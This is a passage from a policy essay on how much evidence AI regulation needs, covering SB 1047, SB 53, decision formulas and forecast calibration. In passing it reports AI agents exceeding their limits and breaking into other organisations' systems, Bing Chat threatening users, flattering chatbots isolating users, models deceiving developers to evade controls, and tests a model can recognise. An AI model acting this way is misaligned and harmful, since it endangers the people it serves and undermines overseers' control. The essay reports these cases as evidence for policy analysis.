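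Anthropic's leaked draft bill also drew criticism from the other direction. It would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised revisions, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The company's head of federal affairs said the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, partly because its ideas about slowing down were too new, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Six weeks later Amodei asked for the government to have much stronger powers. A company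 that only wanted to hamper its rivals would have little reason to let the government halt its own training runs.

Sacks proposes instead that worried companies slow down voluntarily and that product liability discipline the rest (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Anthropic has slowed down a little. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks, and Parekh says it already observes a 14-day version of the waiting period. That is far short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, which suggests how long a company thinks it can wait while its competitors are free to continue. Liability is a weak deterrent when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Amodei supports keeping liability but also wants regulation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

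Mowshowitz makes a different criticism, that Anthropic warns about superintelligence while racing to build it, which encourages others to race too. Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but argues that it can also pull its rivals towards safer practices.

A company's motives are a good reason to examine the rules it drafts, but not to dismiss the risk. The strongest evidence of AI agents exceeding their limits comes from METR and AISI, and the report of more AI-assisted attacks comes from Britain's NCSC. None of these organizations would benefit if startups had to pay for audits. Noah (2026) similarly argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.

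So far the warnings have gained the companies little. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the companies had met political intransigence in Washington. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by late October lawmakers and the White House had begun to see AI leaders as a political liability. Eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, the companies had signed a voluntary accord, but VandeHei and Allen could point to no new laws. This is almost the reverse of the social media case, in which companies played down the harm and legislators believed in it.

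### Null results read as acquittals

Some headline writers treated the Meta papers as clearing Facebook, but experiments that altered feeds for a few months couldn't show how a decade of ranking had affected the country.

Readers could make the same mistake with the AI studies. They could take the biology trial as proof that AI doesn't help beginners, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of beginners' chances of success. The title of Velez and colleagues' study, which includes the phrase "little effect on political views", could suggest that chatbots don't persuade people, but the study found a large effect from one open conversation.

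The opposite mistake is to treat every null result as proof that the study was too short or too small. A believer in filter bubbles can always say that the harm takes longer to appear, and no finite experiment can refute this. The claim becomes testable only if its supporters say in advance how large the effect should be and by when.

### Harms too slow to notice

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) draws the opposite lesson from the history of social media, that the danger is missing slow harms rather than exaggerating them. Its "Trajectory Neglect Thesis" holds that people who concentrate on catastrophes and identifiable incidents will underestimate harm that builds up through everyday use. For example, an assistant might keep agreeing with someone who believes that others can't be trusted. Each reply could be acceptable on its own, but together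 they could slowly isolate the user.

They give three reasons why such harm is hard to see. First, there is no dramatic event and often no single bad answer. Second, the cause is unclear, since people may turn to a chatbot because they are already lonely. Third, researchers have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a period, and the average may hide harm to one group.

Li and colleagues describe the comparison with social media as a source of mechanisms to investigate, and don't assume that repeated use of AI is harmful. The trials they cite had mixed results. In a four-week trial, the type of chatbot and conversation people were assigned had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but the extra use may not have been the cause. In another trial, three weeks with a flattering AI changed how people sought advice and how satisfied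 they were with their real-world social lives.

The social media experiments support part of the thesis. X's algorithm changed whom people followed, which affected what they saw even after they switched it off. A check of individual posts would have missed this. But the history of the filter bubble counts against the idea that slow harms go unnoticed. The supposed harm was gradual and invisible, with no dramatic event, yet it became famous and entered the law. A good story seems to attract attention whether the harm is fast or slow. The thesis may fit AI better, since Allaham and colleagues found that the press paid less attention to risks from how people interact with AI.

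There is also little sign that effects on attitudes keep growing. Nyhan and colleagues' results did not differ between newer and longer-term Facebook users, new users of X's algorithm seemed to catch up with established ones within seven weeks, and the effects of chatbots faded.

Simple arithmetic shows what fading implies. Suppose each week of use shifts a person's attitude by *d*, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives from one week to the next. The total then approaches a ceiling:

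ceiling = d / (1 − r)

In Velez and colleagues' side experiment, the effect of a chatbot that praised social media fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations in three weeks. If it faded at a steady rate, about 84% remained after each week, and repeated weekly shifts could build up to at most about 6.4 times the size of one. A shift of 0.02 a week, which most experiments would miss, could grow to 0.13. About three-quarters of that growth would come in the first eight weeks, though, so a good two-month trial should detect much of it.

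Harm can build up over years only if something keeps the effects from fading. On X, the accounts people had started to follow may have done this. Li and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's memory could do the same if the chatbot stored a mistaken assumption about a user and kept basing advice on it. The longest of these chatbot trials lasted eight weeks, which is too short to find out.

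## How much evidence should an AI rule need?

A rule that imposes little burden needs less evidence than one that could stop a company from releasing a model. Most researchers who debate evidence and AI policy would accept this. They disagree about what governments should do while there is little evidence on the most severe risks, and about whether calls for more evidence help people learn about those risks or just delay regulation.

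California has considered both kinds of rule. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 was much easier to justify on the evidence of the time. But before passing it, legislators weakened several of the provisions that would have produced new evidence.

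### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. An analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described them as so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist". Developers would have needed a safety plan before training began and a way to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

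Several of California's members of Congress urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, writing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that any California rule "must be based on empirical evidence and science". But he also agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

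His other objections concerned the bill's scope. Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". It would also have applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, complained in a statement published by the California State Senate that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. But a threshold based on size can have both faults, because it can exclude dangerous small models and cover harmless uses of large ones.

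Wiener also denied that the bill lacked empirical support. Newsom's appeal to evidence was incomplete because he did not say what finding would have been enough. A state that won't wait for a catastrophe has to decide which earlier signs would justify acting. Newsom handed part of that question to experts. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he said he would work with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of leading models and their risks.

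### A higher standard for costlier rules

Five days before the veto, Li and 16 other researchers had already published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argue that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warn that major legislation may do more harm than good if lawmakers don't clearly understand the risk.

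They want researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the risk that AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. The laboratory trial on biological weapons did this by giving its control group internet access. They also recommend a blueprint stating in advance which policy should follow from each finding.

The history of social media feeds supports caution. A later experiment on Facebook suggests that if legislators had forced every platform to use a chronological feed in 2015, people would have seen a larger share of untrustworthy content and felt no warmer towards the other political party.

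A high standard is hard to apply, though, if nobody has the job of deciding when the evidence meets it. Health agencies have formal systems for grading evidence, but Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds no established process for AI researchers to reach a consensus to inform policymakers, and proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, create one. Until such a process exists, opponents of a rule can always say the evidence falls short. The 2024 statement also links the standard to how much a policy commits a government to, but doesn't address whether a larger potential harm should lower the standard.

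The same 17 researchers and three others published a fuller version in *Science* in July 2025. Rishi Bommasani, the lead author, said in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that the paper's key idea was that policy can speed up the production of evidence "to avoid being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". This emphasis differs noticeably from that of the earlier statement and brings the group close to its critics.

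### Guesses as grounds for law

Arvind Narayanan signed both papers, but he and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from earlier crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from thousands of small ones and physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither past cases nor a reliable theory, so their numbers are guesses.

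The guesses also differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster" (someone trained in forecasting and good at it) put it at 0.38%. The two groups still differed this much after spending months trying to persuade each other.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on political grounds, that a democratic government owes the people it restricts a justification they could reasonably be expected to accept, and that a forecaster's hunch does not provide one. They still favor government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend measures that would help however AI turns out, such as research on risks, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

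A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that a measure needs a stronger justification if it restricts an activity because of harm that has not yet happened, if the burden falls on toolmakers instead of the people who misuse the tools, or if the government bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. By this test, SB 53 needs a fairly modest justification. SB 1047 needed a stronger one, because it could have blocked a release to prevent harm that other people might do. An emergency order to halt a training run would need the strongest.

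Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. For instance, governments could screen synthetic biology orders more strictly and help hospitals and schools find flaws in their software. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

One reader of the 2024 essay replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of existential risk as ungrounded, yet they say that restricting AI development would probably increase that risk, which is also a forecast without past cases. The reader added that a good policy should help whether the risk is high or negligible. Both points seem right. Resilience also has a practical weakness, because it depends on many agencies spending money and working together, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government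 has done little of this.

Their argument about past cases is also stronger for extinction than for lesser harms. Since July 2026, AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems. A regulator who wants to prevent more break-ins does not need an estimate of the chance of extinction.

### Doubt as a tactic

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the sharpest criticism of the high standard in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that a government that waits for strong evidence before regulating may never get any, because the companies it would regulate hold much of that evidence. In February 2023, for example, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and even threatened them. Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

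They add that researchers study what is easy to measure, and that a good safety record can mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart shortly after launch in 1986.

Demands for more evidence also have an ugly history. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of denial, later wrote: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues hear the same argument in the debate over AI. They point out that five of the 17 authors of the 2024 statement had ties to companies that it did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or computing startups. (The version in *Science*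 did list such roles.)

The comparison with tobacco is a useful reminder to consider who controls the evidence, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a risk is real. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had reported that smoking caused lung cancer, so the industry was denying evidence that existed. Nobody had comparable evidence in 2024 that AI would cause mass casualties. A company with a selfish reason to call the evidence thin can still be right, as Meta largely was about filter bubbles. Company ties are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't show that it's wrong.

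Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule will help produce the missing evidence.

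They list 15 process measures, including registering models, documenting security, assessing risks and reporting incidents. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, the creation of a government institute to study AI.

Casper and colleagues argue that 15 new duties would not be too many for companies, because the leading developers have already promised to do many of these things. The information could lead to stricter laws later, as some might fear, but only if legislators found it persuasive, and that is not a good reason for a democracy to go without it.

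These replies are mostly sound, though they understate the burden of process rules. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU because of rules that were largely about process. Such rules can also produce paperwork instead of evidence, as the DSA's risk assessments have done on polarisation, so legislators who want evidence have to specify what companies must measure.

### Precaution

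Under the common form of the precautionary principle, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Stronger versions require developers to prove that their technology is safe.

The best argument for regulating before the evidence is conclusive is that some mistakes are easier to undo than others. A legislature can repeal an unnecessary rule, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Germany's constitutional court reasons similarly about diversity of opinion. Early warnings can also be right. Casper and colleagues quote a history of the ozone layer in which scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it.

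But precaution can fail too. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, fearing criminals would use it. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. A restriction can even create a new danger. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if only a few companies may build powerful models, many services will depend on the same models, and a single flaw will affect all those services.

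The strong version of the principle is therefore hard to apply when both a technology and restricting it carry risks. The common version is reasonable, but it doesn't specify how likely a harm must be to justify action, or how much a legislator should spend on preventing it.

### A decision rule

A simple formula brings these considerations together. A government should act if:

p × e × L > C

- *p* is the chance that the claim of harm is true
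- *e* is the share of the harm that the rule would avert
- *L* is the size of the harm
- *C* is the cost of the rule, including any benefits that people lose because of it

Dividing both sides by *e* × *L* shows that *p* must exceed *C* / (*e* × *L*) to justify a rule. Suppose a rule would avert 10 units of harm if the claim were true. If *C* is 8, the claim must be more than 80% likely. If *C* is 0.5, anything above 5% is enough. The high standard for committal policy and the low standard for process rules both follow from this formula, so the two camps disagree less than they seem to.

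Public debate concentrates on *p*, the probability that the claim is true, but a rule aimed at the wrong mechanism fails however likely the claim is. Suppose a harm of 100 units is 90% likely, and a rule that costs 5 units would avert only 2% of it. The rule's expected benefit is 1.8 units (0.9 × 0.02 × 100), which is less than its cost. A rule with the same cost that averts half of an equally large harm has an expected benefit of 10 units (0.2 × 0.5 × 100), even if that harm is only 20% likely. Research confirming the first harm would not justify the first rule, because certainty would raise its expected benefit only to 2 units.

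A mandate for chronological feeds may be such a rule. Political hostility could be doing enormous damage, but a feed that doesn't reduce hostility prevents none of that damage. Developers' safety plans have the same weakness against criminals who hack with open models. Newsom's remark about small models was also an objection to *e*, and a stronger one than his general appeal to science.

The formula works badly when *L* is enormous and *p* is a guess. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units, and a rule costing 5 units would avert a tenth of that loss. The rule is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.5%. The experts' 3% estimate from the 2022 tournament gives an expected benefit of 30 units, while the superforecasters' 0.38% gives 3.8, less than the rule's cost. The two groups would reach opposite decisions, and nobody can show which is right.

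Narayanan and Kapoor are right to distrust such calculations. But a government that rejects the rule without doing them is still guessing, because it is acting as if *p* were below 0.5%. And if restricting AI development would increase the risk, as they argue, then *e* is negative for that policy and no *L*, however large, could justify it. How a rule would work therefore deserves at least as much study as the probability of the harm.

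### What waiting is worth

The formula assumes that a government must decide today, but the government could instead wait for a better study. Suppose *p* is 0.5, the rule costs 4, and it would avert 10 units of harm if the claim were true (*e* × *L* = 10). A government that waits will adopt the rule only if the study confirms the claim, so it never pays for a useless rule.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
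|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.5 × 10 − 4 | 1 |
| Wait for a decisive study, with no cost of delay | 0.5 × (10 − 4) | 3 |
| Wait, but delay forfeits half of the avertable harm | 0.5 × (5 − 4) | 0.5 |
| Pay 0.2 to get the study sooner, so that delay forfeits only a tenth | 0.5 × (9 − 4) − 0.2 | 2.3 |

Waiting is worth three times as much as acting if delay loses none of the benefit, but only half as much if delay loses half of it. With these numbers, the two choices are worth the same when delay loses 40% of the benefit.

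The last row uses invented figures to illustrate the argument of Casper and colleagues. When delay is harmful, a rule that imposes little burden and produces evidence sooner can be better than either acting immediately or simply waiting. This advantage disappears if the rule produces reports with no useful information.

Real studies are seldom decisive. If a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, waiting for it is worth 2, compared with 3 for a decisive study, even if the delay does no harm. At 60%, waiting is worth 1, the same as acting now. A government that had waited for the laboratory trial on biological weapons would have got inconclusive results about outdated models. A slow study of AI becomes less accurate as the models change, so waiting is a worse choice for AI than it was for feeds.

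No catastrophe happened in the year California waited after the veto. That doesn't prove the veto was right, since a bad decision can turn out well. But the state gathered advice during that year, then chose the kind of rule that does best under this arithmetic when there is little evidence.

### What SB 53 kept and lost

Newsom's working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. Among other things, the group recommended that outsiders assess models. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), legislators describe "a robust and transparent evidence environment" as a way to protect consumers and recognise good safety practices. The law gives the state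 no power to block a model.

Legislators made several concessions to opponents, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists. They dropped mandatory independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, made companies' assessments of models for internal use confidential, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The strictest duties now apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which the maximum fine is at most 0.2% of that revenue.

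Two other schemes use similar tools. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. In the United States, six companies have agreed under the voluntary White House Accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

| Design | What exists in December 2026 | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | SB 53: within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. EU code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Staff time; possible lawsuits |
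| Outside testing and audits | SB 53: companies disclose how far outsiders took part. EU code: outside evaluators, with exceptions. White House Accord: auditors | Fees; scarce experts; risk of leaks |
| If-then commitments | SB 53 and EU code: companies set risk thresholds and describe their responses | Small until a model crosses a threshold, then delay |
| Review and expiry | SB 53: yearly review of its definitions from 2027. EU: the Commission can change the compute threshold | Uncertainty for companies; repeated lobbying |

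### Incident reporting

Incident reports can supply some of the past cases that Narayanan and Kapoor say are missing. Regulators could learn about AI disasters by counting near misses, as astronomers learn about large asteroid impacts by counting small ones.

SB 53 collects few reports of incidents that caused no harm. The committee's list of changes includes limiting some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm. A company must now report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only under a broad reading of the law. The EU's code seems to fit that attack better, because it sets a separate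 five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model.

Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an opposing lawyer can use an engineer's email about a danger against them, which discourages people from writing such things down. Confidential reporting reduces that fear, but it also keeps the evidence from outside researchers. From January 2027 the office will send the legislature a yearly summary without names. There are so few frontier developers that removing anything that could identify them may leave little to learn from.

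### Outside testing

Under an earlier draft of SB 53, yearly outside audits would have begun in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The audits would have checked whether a company followed its own safety protocols, not what its models could do, so a company with weak protocols could have passed easily. Auditors can also be lenient, as Meta's were about its alternative feed.

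The White House Accord may have a similar problem. Reuters reported that minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The first auditors may therefore start work before they know what to check companies against.

Testing models directly costs more, but not much by the industry's standards. The biology trial cost less than 2% of the $100 million in computing power that would have brought a model under SB 1047. In the Stanford interview, Bommasani recommends a cheaper addition, a safe harbour for outsiders who test a model's safety in good faith. At present, a researcher who breaks a model's safeguards to study misuse may violate the company's terms of service.

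### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a company or government states in advance what it will do if a test gives a certain result. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that gives beginners substantial help with a biological weapon until its safeguards pass an outside test. People who disagree about whether or when such a model will arrive can still agree on the response. This was the purpose of the blueprint in the 2024 statement.

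Such a commitment also reduces the loss from waiting, because a government that has already agreed on its response can act sooner when the evidence arrives. It can therefore get closer to the 3 units that a decisive study is worth in the example. If the evidence never arrives, the government will have used few resources.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds and corresponding safeguards, and to follow them. Companies can be punished for breaking these commitments, but each company chooses its own and can weaken them later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Amodei has proposed an agency that would hold back models that lack matching safeguards. This would turn the company commitments into a public requirement, but no such agency exists.

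The trigger is the hardest part to design. An overly sensitive test delays harmless models, and a test that a model can recognise may never go off. A trigger that requires an actual disaster comes too late to prevent the first one.

### Review and expiry

SB 53 asks the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting in January 2027. Updates matter most for the compute threshold, which already misses many capable models. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Legislators removed that power, so an outdated definition will stay in force until they pass another law. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament, which is faster but gives unelected officials more say over who has to comply.

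An expiry clause goes further, because the law lapses unless legislators renew it. In the earlier example, acting at once was worth 1 unit when the government had to pay the full cost of 4 even if the claim proved false. Suppose instead that the law expires when the study comes out, after half of the cost has been paid, and that legislators renew it only if the study confirms the claim. Acting at once is then worth 2 units (0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2).

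SB 53 has no expiry date. This is probably sensible for a law that mainly collects information, since a lack of evidence is a reason to keep collecting it. The case for expiry is much stronger for rules that restrict what companies can release, but those rules still have to last long enough for somebody to do the research. If a five-year law against filter bubbles had passed in 2011, it would have expired in 2016, seven years before the first large experiments on feeds were published.

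## How can claims about AI risk be kept calibrated?

Whether an AI rule is worth adopting depends partly on how likely the harm is, which is usually a matter of judgement. A person's estimates are calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that about 70 of every 100 events they call 70% likely happen. In recent years most forecasters have underestimated how capable AI would become. Their record on harm from AI is shorter and more mixed, and they have no record on human extinction.

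Claims about AI risk are easiest to keep calibrated when events could contradict them within a few years. Few public claims meet that condition, but people can restate many of them so that they do.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a commentator makes ten predictions about AI, gives each a 90% chance, and sees six come true. A common measure of the error is the Brier score, which counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't:

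Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Each of the six successes adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the four failures adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 3.3, which divided by ten forecasts gives a score of 0.33. If the commentator had said 60% every time, the score would have been 0.24, which is better because lower scores are better.

The 60% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they are hardly better than saying 50% every time, which scores 0.25. A forecaster who could tell the cases apart and gave 90% to the six that happened and 10% to the four that didn't would score 0.01. So calibration keeps people from claiming more than they know, without adding to their knowledge.

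Overconfidence can show up before anyone knows the answers. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini describes asking people for ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer. One question was what share of the other entrants the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest. People gave such narrow ranges that, whatever the result, at most half of the ranges could contain it.

### The record on capability

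The 2022 tournament that produced the 3% and 0.38% estimates of extinction risk also asked about nearer events. It had 169 participants, both superforecasters and specialists in the various risks, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

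| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the specialists' is 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. But all four results came from the same wave of progress, so these misses are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

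The same people were also too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though it didn't clearly beat the formula either.

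In surveys of AI researchers, forecasts for human-level AI have moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date in one series went from 2061 in a 2018 paper to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The review leaves open whether the researchers were responding to evidence or following an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. It is also hard to tell whether researchers have changed their minds when different people answer each survey.

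The Forecasting Research Institute reduces that problem by repeatedly questioning the same people on its expert panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 panellists over nine months. Experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI would matter by 2040, and the superforecasters, who had started lower, moved about twice as far.

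Experts' forecasts may still have been rising too slowly. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of forecasts with outcomes, covering 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more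 than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

Todd attributes the errors in these forecasts partly to misreading growth. While scores are low, they tend to multiply, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a later rise from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. Todd also expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to slow down, but it didn't.

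Some forecasts of AI progress were too bold. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Lifland and Kokotajlo co-wrote and published in April 2025, described extremely fast progress. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculated that the measures they could check had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), counts four misses among five settled predictions, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its count doesn't describe forecasters in general, but it does show that believing the boldest forecasts is a poor way to correct for past underestimates.

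### Harm is harder to forecast

A capability causes harm only if someone gains access to it, misuses it or fails to control it, and existing defences don't prevent the harm. A forecaster can be right about the capability but wrong about any of these steps.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey that asked for forecasts of both AI's abilities and its effects outside the laboratory. Three-quarters of the 421 participants saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every human job would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Their median forecasts for 2025 were close on most tests of ability. For example, they expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected three leading companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion,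 but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Forecasts of harm have been both too high and too low. Deepfakes became as cheap as people had predicted, but they did not radically disrupt the 2024 elections. AI-assisted cyberattacks rose within months of the British warning about them. On biological weapons, Epoch AI cites a study in which superforecasters and biologists greatly underestimated how much AI could help, but in the laboratory trial of beginners, most forecasters expected AI to help more than it did. Todd points out that most forecasters, Todd included, were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

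No single correction applies to every forecast about AI, but surprises about capability should still affect estimates of harm. Suppose someone gave a 20% chance that AI would gain a certain ability by 2030, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it did. Their overall estimate of catastrophe from that ability was 1% (0.2 × 0.05). If AI gains the ability in 2026, the estimate should rise to 5%. A person who leaves it at 1% has in effect cut the second figure from 5% to 1%. New evidence about safeguards might justify that, but they should be able to say what that evidence is.

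### Can anyone estimate the chance of extinction?

Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasters have no past cases or reliable theory of AI extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that trusting people who have forecast other things well doesn't solve this problem for rare disasters.

Two hypothetical forecasters know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never gives a probability below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. This barely affects the second forecaster's Brier score, because a forecast of 1% for something that doesn't happen adds only 0.01² = 0.0001. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, they would need about a trillion forecasts before the exact forecaster was 95% likely to have the better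 score.

That number overstates the problem, because most of it comes from the luck of getting different questions. If both forecasters answered the same ones, a similar calculation gives about 80,000 questions, or about 800 if every event had a true probability below 1%. But nobody has 800 settled questions that resemble human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the case they care about. The tournament's results also support them, since participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

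Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates of AI risk to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. And under the logarithmic score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to give a higher probability. They set aside the reasons estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. That may be a good principle for legislators, but a calibrated estimate has to allow for both kinds of error. The superforecasters they trust most were also the most surprised by AI's progress.

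People can draw the wrong conclusion from even a sound number. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

Defenders of these estimates reply that an official who calls a risk "negligible" is also making a forecast, but one that is harder to examine. Numerical estimates also make it easier to see when forecasters change their minds. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion, while commentators were still flatly predicting that Russia would or would not invade. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, which have many precedents and soon prove a forecaster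 right or wrong, but a much weaker one for forecasting extinction.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests still putting numbers on risk but separating evidence from ignorance. For example, suppose a die has a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces nobody has seen. One face in six is known to have a star, which Lohn calls Belief, and up to four in six could have one, which Lohn calls Plausibility. A person who had to give a single probability might say one in three, the share of stars among the visible faces, but that number would hide the fact that half the faces are unseen.

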